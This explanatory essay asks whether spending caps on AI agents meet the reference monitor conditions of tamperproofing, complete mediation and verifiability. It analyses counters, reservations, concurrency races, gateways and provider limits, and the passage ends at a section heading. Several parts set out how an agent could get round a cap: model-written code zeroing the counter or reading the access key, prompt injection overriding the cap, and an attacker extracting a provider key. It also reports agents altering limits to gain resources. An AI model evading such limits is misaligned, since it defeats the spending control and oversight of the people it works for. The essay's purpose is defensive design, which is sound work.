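# Can a resource cap on AI agents meet the requirements of a reference monitor?

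## The three conditions, and what changes when the protected thing is a quantity

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses each action and ordinary software carries it out. A tool call is a request from the model for something outside itself, such as a shell command, a web request or a payment. The result goes back to the model, which chooses another action, and this loop can run unattended for hours. Each turn uses resources. Model providers charge by the token (a fragment of text, often shorter than a word), cloud companies charge for processor time, and some tools spend money directly. People who deploy agents therefore often set a resource cap, an upper limit on the total an agent may use over a task or a period, such as $10 for repairing a bug.

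A cap needs a meter, which measures and records how much the agent has used, and an enforcer, which allows or refuses the next use based on that record and the cap. Since 1972, computer security has had a standard for how far to trust such an arrangement: the reference monitor, an abstract component that checks every access by a program to a protected resource against a policy. Its conditions were written with classified files in mind, but with a budget, the answer to each request depends on all the requests before it.

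### Anderson's report

The requirements for a reference monitor come from James Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), written for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted users with different security clearances, and some with none, to share one machine. Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs to take over the operating system that keeps users apart. Commercial systems of the day had controls, but their designers had assumed that any violation would be accidental, so the controls served only "to contain accidents or errors". Every team of testers known to the panel had broken in. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown.

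Anderson distinguishes the reference monitor from the reference validation mechanism. The reference monitor is the concept that every reference by any program to any program, data or device is checked against a list of authorized types of reference. The reference validation mechanism is the hardware and software that do the checking on a real machine. Recent papers on agents use "reference monitor" for both, which is harmless as long as readers remember that the conditions apply to the mechanism, the part that runs and can fail.

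In Anderson's wording, the mechanism "must be tamper proof", it "must always be invoked", and it must be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) is blunter about size, requiring a mechanism small enough to test exhaustively if necessary. Anderson equates this with being able to prove the mechanism correct.

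"Always invoked", also called complete mediation, means that every access to the resource must go through the check, even when the program is privileged. Anderson argues that if some programs are exempt from the check, they become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamperproof and verifiable. "Tamperproof" means that the limited program cannot change the check, its rules or its records. "Verifiable" means that the mechanism is small and simple enough for someone to establish whether it works.

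None of these conditions is much use without the others. If a program can rewrite the check, it can have every request approved, even if the system always consults the check. A check that nobody can alter doesn't help if a program can bypass it. The claims that the check is always invoked and cannot be altered cover every path through the system, so nobody can confirm them unless the mechanism is small enough to examine. Verification also depends on the other two conditions, because a proof about the check no longer applies once somebody has edited it.

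Anderson's example of failure is a Honeywell computer running an operating system called GCOS III. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, much as a reference monitor would. But programs called the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's checking suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the mechanism would put this gap inside the mechanism, but the mechanism would then have 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and a series of successful break-ins had already shown that it was not tamperproof. Any designer may be tempted to widen the mechanism's boundary to take in a gap, but this makes the mechanism larger and so harder to verify.

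Security engineers now call everything inside that boundary the trusted computing base. For a cap, it is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the cap to hold. The base is usually much larger than the check itself. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) describes the central comparison in a spending cap as one line of arithmetic. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that limits agents' use of resources, and lists what the runtime has to trust: its own managers, the code that assembles them, the services that carry out the actions, the Python interpreter, the database, the host operating system, and the human who approves requests. Nobody could test all of this exhaustively, and turning on the graphical interface adds its whole software supply chain to the list.

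Even a small checker can have faults. *Concordat* (2026) presents a library in which one agent can hand work to another along with a share of its budget. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent could raise its own budget by handing over a negative share. That version also kept running after a dollar budget had run out. The next version fixed both faults, which are the kind that a complete analysis of a small checker ought to catch.

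### What a running total adds

Anderson represents the policy as a matrix, with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted kinds of access in each cell. A program's permission to read a file changes only if an administrator edits the matrix. But under a cap, whether an agent may make a 40-cent call depends on what the agent has already spent, so the same request can be allowed in the morning and refused in the afternoon.

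The enforcer therefore needs a record of past use, and an error in that record affects later decisions. If some use goes unrecorded, every later check starts from a total that is too low. An unguarded route in ordinary access control does less damage, because it exposes only what it leads to and the checks elsewhere remain correct. The record is also harder to protect than a list of permissions. Administrators edit permissions occasionally, but the total changes with every action, so some component must have standing permission to write to it, and the agent must never gain control of that component.

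A resource cap also has to handle actions that vary in cost. Permission to read a file is the same whether the file is long or short, whereas one model call may cost two cents and the next two dollars, depending on the length of the answer. The enforcer has to calculate what an action could cost before allowing it. It also has to check and update the total in one indivisible step, or two requests can both pass against the same old total.

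Anderson set some matters aside, including the positive identification of every user, which the reference monitor concept assumes. A resource cap depends heavily on this assumption. If an agent can open a second account with a provider or find somebody else's access key, the meter records its usage under two customers, each with a separate total.

### Why a monitor can enforce a cap at all

Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows which policies a monitor of this kind can enforce. The monitor watches a program's steps as they happen and stops the program when it is about to break the policy. It cannot look into the future or compare the run with other possible runs, so it can enforce only safety properties, meaning policies under which every forbidden run becomes irreparably bad after some finite number of steps.

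A cap fits the definition. Schneider does not discuss spending, but the application is short. Let c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on be the costs of an agent's actions in order, and let the policy be that the total never exceeds B:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B, for every k.

"Total use never exceeds B" is a safety property. Any run that breaks this policy has a first action at which the total passes B, and no continuation after that action can repair the violation, because the total will still have passed B at that point. The policy resembles access rules that depend on a program's history, which Basin et al. (2012) give as a standard example of safety properties.

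Whether a cap is a safety property depends on its wording. "The final bill is at most $10" is not a safety property if refunds are possible, because a run that has reached $12 may still end at $10 or less. A monitor cannot rely on a refund that might never arrive, so it has to keep the running total at or below $10 throughout.

Memory is not an obstacle for a cap, because the enforcer never has to count past B. If amounts are in whole cents, the running total under a $10 cap has only 1,001 possible values. Schneider notes that some other policies about sums need a record that grows without bound.

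A rule must be a safety property to be enforceable, but not every safety property can be enforced. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a set number of seconds. A monitor cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing even after it stops the program. Caps have the same problem when charges accrue over time. If an agent has rented a server by the hour, halting the agent does not stop the charges. The enforcer needs either the power to shut the server down or a rule that counts the full rental cost against the cap at the start.

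Schneider's other assumptions restate Anderson's conditions. The monitor's input must be correct and complete, which complete mediation can ensure, and the monitored program must not be able to write to the monitor's variables. Schneider also warns that a rule about sending messages means little until someone has identified every way to send one, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. Similarly, a cap means little until someone has identified every way to incur a charge.

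Counts of such routes can be wrong. *Governed MCP* (2026), which describes an operating system with a built-in check on agents' tool calls, first claimed that all 123 paths from agent to system passed through a check, but withdrew the claim after a later count on the running system found 59 paths, 43 of them with a check. Coverage also depends on where the check sits. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the point where the agent's software dispatches tool calls covers only the actions that the agent declares, and argues for a monitor at the machine's input and output instead. For example, an agent may declare one action, "run the test script", and the script may make forty paid calls.

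### The admission rule

A monitor that can stop a run can enforce a cap, then, provided every charge reaches it in time. "In time" is awkward, because the exact charge for a model call exists only once the call is over. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, observe that developers today mostly measure agents' costs after execution. The way out is to decide on the most that an action could cost, and to set that amount aside beforehand. The amount is a reservation. Once the outcome is known, settlement replaces the reservation with the actual charge. The enforcer allows an action only if

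spent + reserved + the action's maximum cost ≤ B,

where "reserved" covers all actions still in progress.

The rule maintains the invariant that spent plus reserved never exceeds B. The sum starts at zero. Admitting an action adds its maximum cost to the reserved amount, and the rule permits this only if the sum stays within B. Settlement replaces the reservation with a charge that is no larger, so the sum cannot rise. Spent alone therefore never exceeds B either.

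Suppose the cap is $10, the agent has spent $9.20, nothing else is in progress, and the next call may cost up to $1.50. The enforcer adds $9.20 and $1.50, gets $10.70, and refuses the call. An enforcer that checks only after each call would let it run, because $9.20 is below $10. If the call then costs the full $1.50, the agent ends up 70 cents over the cap, and the enforcer blocks only the next call. Overshoot is use beyond the cap before the enforcer stops it. Khan found that two common kinds of cost tracker let one overshooting call through before refusing the next.

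Reserving has a price, which shows when the call turns out to be cheap.

| Enforcer | The call would cost $0.30 | The call would cost $1.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks after the call | Call runs, total $9.50 | Call runs, total $10.70 |
| Reserves $1.50 before the call | Call refused, total $9.20 | Call refused, total $9.20 |
| Limits the call to $0.80 and reserves that | Call runs, total $9.50 | Call cut short, total at most $10.00 |

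An enforcer with 80 cents left may refuse a call that would have cost 30 cents, because it cannot know the price in advance. In Schneider's framework, a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces the looser one, though it stops some runs that would have been fine. At the extreme, an enforcer that refuses every call respects every cap. Khan reports that one implementation's default estimator reserves four to six times what calls actually cost. At five times, an agent with a dollar left can make only calls that actually cost about 20 cents or less.

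The approach in the table's last row is often the sensible one for model calls, because most providers let the caller limit the length of an answer. *MeterRouter* (2026), a method for choosing which model each agent in a group should use, converts the remaining money into a hard limit on the tokens of the next answer. If 80 cents remain, the input will cost 20 cents, and output costs $15 per million tokens, then 60 cents pays for 40,000 tokens and the enforcer sets the limit there. (*MeterRouter* also holds back enough for any agent that must still follow.)

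The maximum has to come from prices and limits of this kind rather than from the agent's own estimate. Lin and colleagues had models predict a range for the budget they would still need. Even after the models were trained for the task, their ranges contained the true figure at most 47% of the time.

A maximum computed from prices still rests on assumptions, which Khan lists. The estimate of the input must never fall below what the provider bills, the provider must respect the limit on output, prices must not change mid-session, and the usage report used for settlement must not understate the charge. Under these assumptions, Khan shows that total charges cannot exceed total reservations, and total reservations cannot exceed the cap. Reasoning models, which write hidden text before they answer, break the assumption about output. According to Khan, providers bill for the hidden tokens but the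 caller's limit does not bound them, so the charge may exceed the reserved maximum.

The enforcer also needs a rule for crashes. If the connection drops after it has sent a request, the provider may have done the work even though no reply arrived. Zhang's runtime releases a reservation only when it can certify that the action never started. When the outcome is ambiguous and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved amount as used. This can overcount what the agent used, but a cap should err in that direction because undercounting could let the agent exceed its limit.

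### Many calls at once

Agents often issue several calls together, and spending can then far exceed the cap if the enforcer checks the total without reserving money for each call. Suppose it checks only whether spent is below B. With $9.20 spent, twenty simultaneous calls of up to $1.50 each all pass, because the enforcer checks each against the same total, and the bill can reach $39.20. If n calls of maximum cost m arrive when spending is just under the cap, the overshoot can be as much as n × m, and the cap itself does not limit n.

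Rejecting any operation whose maximum cost exceeds what remains, without reserving quota for those that fit, does little to limit overshoot. Zhang calls this a nonreserving preflight check. Suppose each of the twenty calls costs at most 50 cents. Each passes, because it alone would bring the total to at most $9.70, which is within the cap, but together they can bring it to $19.20. The check lowers the bound on the overshoot only from n × m to (n − 1) × m. If the enforcer reserves each call's maximum cost, it admits one call and refuses the rest until that call settles.

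The reservation must also take effect in the same step as the check. If two requests read the record before either has written to it, both will pass the check and the reservations will come too late. Khan reproduced this race with delegated tasks that spent from one budget at the same time. The total exceeded the cap in all 30 runs without a lock on the shared counter, and in none of the 30 runs with one.

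*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that suspends a tool call, works out the state that would follow, and tests that state against the policy. The monitor then either discards the new state or runs the tool and commits it. This cycle ties the check to the update, as a cap requires, but the model treats an agent's run as a sequence of calls, which can hide a problem with concurrent ones. If two calls start from the same state, each can pass on its own even though together they exceed the cap. An implementation therefore has to enforce the order that the model assumes.

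### Which agent the cap has to hold against

How strictly to apply the conditions depends on what the agent might do when it reaches the cap. The mildest case is an agent that makes mistakes, such as retrying a failing call all night or feeding an ever longer history back to the model. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed overruns shows that such accidents recur across independently developed projects. This kind of agent is not trying to defeat the cap, so a counter will usually stop it even if the agent could overwrite the counter. Gaps in coverage still matter, because the agent can stumble on an unmetered route. For example, when its usual tool fails, it may write a script that calls the provider directly.

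An attacker can plant instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or a code repository, and the model may follow them. Zhang assumes an adversary who can control such files and the results of tools, who may know the tools' names, and who may lead the model through several steps that each look reasonable. Writing the cap into the agent's instructions doesn't prevent this attack. As *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues, the rule and the planted text reach the model in the same input, so the text can override the rule however carefully the rule is worded. The check has to sit outside the model and cover every path. A second model acting as the monitor is still partly vulnerable, because it also reads text that the agent controls.

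An agent may also seek more resources with no attacker involved, because they would help it finish its task. Agents have already altered or got around limits in real incidents. Such an agent is very close to Anderson's malicious user, who has legitimate access and the ability to program. Anderson's panel saw no need to separate the foreign agent from the disgruntled insider, and preferred the term "malicious user" partly because it avoids futile arguments about a person's motives. The same choice makes sense for AI agents, since a cap has to hold against whatever actions the agent can take, regardless of what goes on inside it. An attacker steering the agent can use the same actions, so a cap must meet all three conditions in full in both cases.

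An agent's tools matter as much as its motive. Anderson thought that a system that accepted only database queries could be made reasonably secure on the machines of 1972, as long as its users couldn't do general programming and nobody had hidden a trapdoor in the underlying software. An agent with a fixed set of tools is like those users, but an agent with a shell can write programs and try every route on the machine.

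Whether a particular enforcer meets the requirements of a reference monitor depends on who meters the use, and from whose figures; who enforces the cap, and whether the agent can reach that component; what routes lead to the resource, including unintended ones; and what must be trusted for those answers to hold. Improving one of these can worsen another. For example, moving the enforcer from the agent's own program to the provider's servers puts it out of the agent's reach, but it also adds the provider's billing system, which the customer cannot inspect, to the trusted computing base.

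## Spending counters inside agent frameworks

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library such as LangChain or CrewAI that sends requests to the model, runs the tools and passes the results back. A few extra lines of code can add up the cost of every model call the framework makes and stop the agent at a limit. This kind of enforcer is easy to build but poorly protected, because it shares a program with the agent's tools, many other libraries and usually the access key that lets its holder charge the developer's account.

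To study such counters, Khan collected public reports of overruns and built a library, in the programming language Rust, that rules out one kind of mistake.

### A catalogue of overruns

Khan surveyed agent projects on GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults. To qualify, a project needed at least 1,000 stars (users' bookmarks) and either a budget, cost or token limit or a report of runaway spending. Khan searched the fault reports of the 21 qualifying projects for words such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". In the first round, a language model narrowed down about 950 results, and a person classified those that remained. The recorded survey lists 167 candidates. Khan kept 110, each of which gave a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the wider problem.

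Of the 110, 63 are confirmed overruns, in which a user reported excess costs with reproducible symptoms. The other 47 are supplementary: 28 in which a maintainer acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken, 14 requests for such a control, and five borderline cases. The largest single loss was about $2,150. One user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spent $235 in four days because a loop kept condensing the conversation. In another report, a single image encoded as text came to 254,201 tokens, 31 times what the model could accept.

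Khan sorted all 110 entries, including the supplementary ones, into eight clusters by what drove up the cost.

| Cluster | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent or framework keeps retrying | 27 | 12 |
| Costs are invisible or miscounted | 22 | 9 |
| The model's input keeps growing | 13 | 7 |
| Storage multiplies the cost | 13 | 5 |
| A budget control is missing or broken | 12 | 6 |
| Several sub-agents spend at once | 11 | 6 |
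| The framework silently drops a setting meant for the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media multiply the cost | 6 | 2 |

A second person classified the entries without seeing the original labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.837 for the type of case (fixed bug, unfixed bug, maintainer's statement or feature request). It was only 0.44 for the cluster, so the counts in the table are rough. Many entries fit two clusters. For example, a framework that ignores the setting for turning off retries has both a dropped setting and a retry loop. The 0.837 doesn't directly support the number 63 either, because the confirmed overruns come from a separate grouping, and the raters agreed least on whether a case was an unfixed bug or a feature request.

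The catalogue shows that overruns recur across independent projects, but not how common they are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such failures, and nobody counted the agents that ran without trouble. To check for this bias, Khan took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for cost problems and found candidate overruns in 12 of them. This supports the claim that overruns recur, though one person did all the classifying and most of the entries are based on a title and a first comment.

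Several of the reports describe failures of complete mediation. A token limiter in the framework Mastra did not run on each pass through the agent's loop. Another project's budget control ran only when the agent retrieved something from memory. In cases like these, the cap can fail even when its arithmetic is correct and no one is attacking it.

### Step limits and late checks

Most frameworks that Khan tested could limit an agent's steps, and some developers use that limit in place of a spending cap. This works badly because steps differ in price. Khan gave a looping agent a cap of $0.0054 and ran it on several frameworks and models. With AutoGen's limit set to four turns, the agent spent 32% of the cap on GPT-4o mini and 908% on Claude Haiku 4.5. With CrewAI's limit set to five iterations, it spent 1,395% of the cap on the Claude model.

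Adding up dollars works much better, even when the check comes late. With a counter that checked the total after each call, spending ended at 113% to 168% of the cap, depending on the model. Such libraries are easy to find. *Crate token_budget_pool* describes a small Rust library in which several tasks share one budget and each records its spending after every response. The library processes these updates one at a time, so none gets lost, but by then the provider has already charged for the response that crosses the limit.

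### A budget that the program cannot copy

Khan's library reserves money before each call and protects the record with Rust's compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program. In Rust, every value has one owner. When one part of a program hands a value to another, the value moves, and the compiler rejects any code that later uses it under the old name. Some types allow copying, but Khan's budget type does not. It is affine, meaning that a program can use each value at most once.

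A program with a budget of $1 might use the library as follows.

1. Before a call that could cost 10 cents, the program asks to spend that amount. This uses up the $1 budget and produces a new budget of 90 cents, with a receipt for the 10 cents.
2. If another line of code tries to spend from the original $1 budget, the compiler rejects the program, so the mistake never reaches a user.
3. To delegate work, the program splits the 90 cents into, say, 60 cents for itself and 30 cents for a sub-agent. This uses up the 90-cent budget, and once the program has handed over the 30 cents it cannot spend them.
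4. When a call succeeds, the program presents the receipt with the actual charge and gets back the difference. If the call fails, it forfeits the full 10 cents.

Affine types let a program discard a value without using it, so a sub-agent can finish without returning its unspent money. That money is lost, which wastes some of the budget but cannot break the cap. Khan tested the rules with nine short programs that each broke one rule, and the compiler rejected all nine.

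The compiler still cannot check how much money is left, so the library enforces the cap while the program runs, using the admission rule's arithmetic. The types prevent the record from being duplicated, and the estimate links the record to actual spending. If the estimate is too low, a program that passes every compiler check can still overspend.

The library stores amounts as whole numbers that cannot be negative, so an agent can't enlarge its budget by handing over a negative share, as an agent could in the early version of *Concordat*. But the compiler cannot check whether a number is in the right unit. Khan defines one unit as $0.00001, yet a comment in the paper's worked example equates 10,000 units with one cent, when by that definition they are ten cents. Code with this mistake compiles and gives the sub-agent ten times the budget the programmer intended.

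### The shared-counter experiment

Khan tested what the types add by having three sub-agents call a model at the same time under one cap. Each call used 23 units, so the three calls used 69. The estimator reserved 31 units for each call. Five versions of the program ran 30 times each.

| Design | Cap | Calls admitted | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
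| Python, shared counter with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, budget split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, shared budget with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

Without a lock, all three sub-agents read the same total before any recorded a charge, so all three went ahead. None of the three disciplined designs overshot the cap: the locked Python counter, the split Rust budget (tested at two caps) and the locked Rust budget. The last row shows a total of one unit because that version used a much shorter prompt.

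Both methods stayed under the cap but blocked calls that would have fitted. The 60-unit cap had room for two calls, but the locked Python counter admitted only one because two reservations came to 62. Splitting the same cap gave each sub-agent 20 units, less than a single reservation, so none of them did any work.

The model ran with its random variation turned off, so the 30 runs of each version were nearly identical. They show that the race can happen, but not how often it would happen in practice. The unlocked counter was safe whenever the cap was at least 69 units, so a developer who tested it with a cap that high would not have noticed the fault.

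For a single agent, a four-line Python counter with the same estimator did as well as the Rust library, and neither overshot the cap in 30 runs. An agent that makes one call at a time has no other call that could run between the check and the update. A correct lock can give the same result for several agents at once, as the table shows. The library adds protection for a programmer who forgets the lock.

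That protection covers only programs that use the budget type. A Rust programmer can store the total as an ordinary number behind a lock, release the lock after checking the total, make the call, and take the lock again to record the charge. The compiler accepts this code, even though it has the same race as the unlocked Python version.

### What the estimate costs

The library's default estimator counts the bytes in the whole request. A token of text normally takes up at least one byte, so the byte count is a safe upper bound on the number of tokens, though a loose one because an English token is typically several bytes long. For Anthropic's models, the estimator doubles the count to leave room for text that the provider adds to the request. It then adds the price of the longest answer the caller permits.

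Khan compared this method with two tighter ones.

| Method | Amount reserved, relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Byte count with a fixed margin | 6.2 times on average, median 2.5 | Negligible |
| Byte count with a margin adjusted to past calls | Median 2.1 times | Negligible |
| Exact count with the provider's tokenizer | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.7 to 3.9 seconds |

A tokenizer is the software that cuts text into tokens. Using the provider's own tokenizer avoids most of the waste, but an agent that makes hundreds of calls would spend several minutes waiting for counts. The margin of a few percent may also be too small if the provider changes its tokenizer without notice.

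Excess reservations matter most when calls overlap and when the budget is nearly gone. With $1 and calls that cost two cents each, an agent could run 50 calls at once. If each call reserves 6.2 times its actual cost, or 12.4 cents, only eight can run at once. Khan's test on Rig, a Rust agent framework, shows the effect near the end of a budget. Under a five-cent cap, the library allowed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the rest, with 4.04 cents spent. The tasks had cost about 0.18 cents each, so the remaining 0.96 cents would have paid for about five more.

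The quality of the estimate affected the results more than the types did. In the tests with the $0.0054 cap, a Python simulation also reserved money in advance but used a cruder estimator, and it spent 168% of the cap on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 153% on a Llama model. The Rust library never exceeded the cap in these tests. On the Claude model, however, it refused every call, so that result is weak evidence about whether the library can let an agent work under a cap. The better evidence is that Khan recorded no overruns and no wrongful refusals in 160 runs with varying randomness on two models.

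### Hidden reasoning

According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, reasoning models can write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of hidden text, all of which OpenAI bills as output. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* says that its customers also pay for all of the model's thinking, whether the response includes a summary of it or nothing. Anthropic omits the summary by default on many of its models.

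An estimate based on the visible answer can therefore be far too low. One sample response in Anthropic's documentation used 348 output tokens, of which 312 were thinking. An estimate that counted only the remaining 36 would be too low by a factor of almost ten.

The providers' current documentation contradicts Khan's claim that the caller's limit on output does not bound these tokens. Anthropic describes its limit as a hard cap on thinking and visible text combined, and OpenAI's limit also covers both. The confusion may date from OpenAI's first reasoning models, the o1 series. Atty explained on behalf of OpenAI, in *Why was max_tokens changed to max_completion_tokens?*, that the old limit had meant both the number of tokens generated and the number returned. Hidden reasoning made those two numbers differ, so OpenAI required a new setting for o1.

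An enforcer can still reserve a safe maximum if it prices the whole token limit instead of the expected answer, but that maximum can be far larger than the actual charge. OpenAI recommends allowing at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when a developer starts using its reasoning models. At $15 per million output tokens, that reserves 37.5 cents. A sample response in OpenAI's documentation used 1,186 output tokens, which would cost about 1.8 cents, so the reservation would be about 21 times the charge. Khan observed reservations of 12 to 40 times the actual cost when models reasoned at length.

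A lower limit makes the reservation smaller, but the model may reach it while still reasoning. The customer then pays for the input and the reasoning and gets no visible answer. An enforcer that lowers the limit to fit the remaining money will sometimes spend the last of the budget on a call that returns no answer.

Khan recommends controlling reasoning with provider settings, such as a token budget for Claude's thinking, and describes these settings as caps that the provider's servers enforce. But according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the thinking budget is "a target rather than a strict cap", and models from Claude 4.7 onwards reject requests that use it. Its replacement, an effort setting, is only soft guidance. The only firm bound is the limit on total output, which applies to a single request. An agent that uses tools sends many requests in one turn, and the enforcer has to make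 a reservation for each.

Hidden text can also add to the cost of later requests. On newer Claude models, thinking from earlier turns stays in the conversation, and Anthropic bills it again as input. The client may hold only a summary of that thinking or an empty field, so an estimator that counts readable text will underestimate the input too.

### When the usage report is wrong

Settlement depends on the usage figure the provider reports for each call. Khan found four reports in the framework Pydantic AI in which that figure was missing or wrong, and notes that if a program cancels a response partway through, the final figure may never arrive. An in-process counter then refunds too much and cannot detect the error.

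Khan simulated sessions with a two-cent cap, using real pairs of reservations and charges and altering only the reported usage. With accurate reports, none of 1,000 sessions went over the cap. When reported usage was half the true amount, 666 sessions went over, and the average excess across all sessions was 13.9%. When it was a fifth, every session went over, by 138% on average. In a matched run with reports of a fifth, checking the record against the actual bill after every third call reduced the average excess to 22.9%. The library does not include this check, which would need billing data that arrives quickly enough to be useful.

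An enforcer can avoid this dependence by treating each reservation as the final charge, with no refunds. The cap then holds even if the usage reports are wrong, provided that the estimates and prices are right. But with reservations averaging 6.2 times the actual cost, the agent could use only about a sixth of its budget.

### Judging the counter as a reference monitor

An in-process counter is not always invoked, because it counts only the calls that programmers route through it. In Khan's worked example, the connection to the provider and the budget are separate values, so any code that holds the connection can make a call without presenting a budget. A tool that calls a paid service directly also bypasses the counter. *Crate budget_context*, the documentation of another Rust budget library, describes the library as "cooperative", because the limit applies only if code receives a budget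 and consults it, and adds that the library is not a security sandbox. *Crate budgetkernel*, the documentation of a third library, makes refusal optional, since the library reports whether a budget is exhausted and the calling program decides what to do.

Whether the counter is tamperproof depends on who might tamper with it. Rust's rules stop a careless programmer from duplicating a budget, but any code with access to the function that creates budgets can make a new one. Khan restricts that function to a short list of files, which a developer can review. Rust also lets code marked "unsafe" bypass the compiler's protections. Khan's library contains no unsafe code, but a typical Rust agent depends on more than 100 other packages, and unsafe code in any of them could forge a budget. Khan did not measure how much unsafe code those packages contain.

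Most agent frameworks offer less protection because they use Python, which has no move-only values. Python frameworks also account for roughly 70 to 80% of the incidents that Khan kept. Khan's Python version marks a spent budget with a flag, which catches mistakes while the program runs, but any other code in the program can reset the flag.

The counter comes closest to being verifiable. Khan's library has 1,180 lines, with a core of about 225, few enough for a person to examine completely. Khan also ran a program verifier on the source code. It checked 66 obligations and found no errors, though nobody outside the project has audited this work. Khan conjectures that the compiled program keeps the properties of the source code, and estimates that proving this would take one person about 12 months.

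The trusted computing base is far larger than the core. It includes the estimator, the price list, the compiler, the software that schedules concurrent tasks, every package in the program and the provider's usage reports. Khan acknowledges that the cap depends far more on the estimator than on the types. No proof about the library can establish that its estimates will stay high enough, because the provider controls the tokenizer and any text it adds to the request.

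### An agent that can run code in the same process

An agent with a fixed set of tools cannot reach the counter directly, because none of its permitted actions changes the budget. The cap holds against such an agent if every paid action goes through the counter, the estimates are sound, and the program's other code is not malicious. These are strong assumptions, but a developer can check most of them.

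Some agents, however, have a tool that runs model-written code inside the framework's process. In Python, that code can use ordinary operations to set the recorded total to zero, replace the function that performs the check, or read the access key and call the provider directly. Rust's compiler does not prevent this either, because it checked the program before the agent wrote its code. The cap may still work if the agent's code runs in a restricted interpreter with no access to the budget or the key, but the interpreter then protects the cap and belongs in the trusted computing base.

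Running the agent's code in a separate process makes the counter's memory harder to reach, but the code may still be able to get around the cap. Programs often pass their access keys to the processes they start, so a script launched from a shell can find the key and spend money that the counter never records. A script with permission to restart the framework can also reset the total, unless the program saves it somewhere the script cannot write. Khan's budget exists only in the memory of one process. A cap can hold against an agent that runs its own code only if that code can reach neither the access key nor the spending record, so a separate program has to make the paid calls.

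## Spending limits at gateways, model providers and clouds

A separate program that makes the paid calls can keep the access key and the spending record on a machine that the agent cannot reach. Many companies use a gateway for this, which is a server that agents' requests to a service are meant to pass through. Model providers and cloud companies also enforce spending limits on their own servers. An agent with a shell would find either arrangement much harder to tamper with than a counter in its own process. But a gateway covers only the requests that reach it, and the limits enforced by model providers and cloud companies take effect late.

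### One request through a gateway

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single address for models from many providers. A model request typically goes through five steps in such a gateway.

1. The agent sends its request with a key that the gateway issued. The gateway looks up the key, the budget attached to it and the amount spent so far.
2. The gateway compares the two amounts and refuses the request if the budget has run out.
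3. Otherwise, it attaches the provider's key, which the agent never receives, and forwards the request.
4. The provider returns the answer with a report of the tokens used.
5. The gateway multiplies the tokens by its stored prices and adds the result to the record.

The agent's own key works only at the gateway, so a script that finds the key still spends from the same budget. Leaving a provider's key with an agent is much more dangerous. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* describes a case at METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An attacker found an exposed control panel for an agent, prompted the agent to reveal its provider key, and used the key for about three weeks. METR estimated that the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model credits.

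Spending can exceed the limit between steps 2 and 5, because a long answer may take minutes and its cost isn't added to the recorded total until the usage report arrives. As with a counter inside the agent's program, the remedy is to reserve the request's maximum cost during the check in step 2.

A busy gateway may run as several copies, and if each copy keeps its own total, together they can exceed the cap. Microsoft found the same fault while testing TokenOps, its system for controlling the cost of agents. Two agents in separate processes were supposed to share a $2 cap. Each process started its own counter at zero, so the agents could spend $4 between them while every check passed. Microsoft moved the count into one shared ledger.

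By default, TokenOps checks a local copy of the count and updates the shared ledger just after each call. This saves a network round trip but lets an agent act on an outdated total. A stricter setting reads the shared ledger before every call, but simultaneous calls can still exceed the limit unless the ledger also records reservations.

### Why a cap on an account does not stop one run

A gateway usually counts spending by key, user or team, but a runaway agent spends within a single run, which is one task from its first model call to its last. Some monthly caps now act within minutes, so Microsoft overstates the delay when it argues that a monthly cap cannot stop such a run because it acts only after someone has tallied the month's spending. The size of the allowance is a more serious problem. Suppose a team has a monthly cap of $3,000 and gives an agent a task worth $5. If the agent gets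 stuck in a loop on the second day of the month, it can spend the rest of the $3,000, and the cap then blocks the team's other work until the next month.

TokenOps attaches an identifier to each run and counts every call that carries it against one budget, including calls by other agents that take over part of the work. At about 80% of the budget, it switches the run to a cheaper model and tells the agent to answer from what it already has. If the next call could exceed the remaining budget, it lowers the limit on the answer's length or stops the run. In 27 trials, Microsoft found that these measures cut the average cost of a run from $0.068 to $0.014 and raised the number of runs that finished within the cap from 18 to 26.

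Those trials measured savings on ordinary tasks, and the agents were not trying to evade the cap. TokenOps wraps the model client inside the agent's program, so code that calls the provider directly bypasses it, as it would bypass a framework's counter.

A gateway can limit a single run without such a wrapper if it issues a new key for each run and attaches the run's budget to that key. Microsoft acknowledges that LiteLLM's team budgets can cap a loop of many calls, as long as all of them use the team's key. In its reference list, Microsoft also describes LiteLLM's documentation as covering spend reservation and budgets for agent sessions, so gateways may be less limited than its comparison suggests. The agent must not be able to request another key or choose its own run identifier, because it could then get a new budget.

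### Limits that the seller enforces

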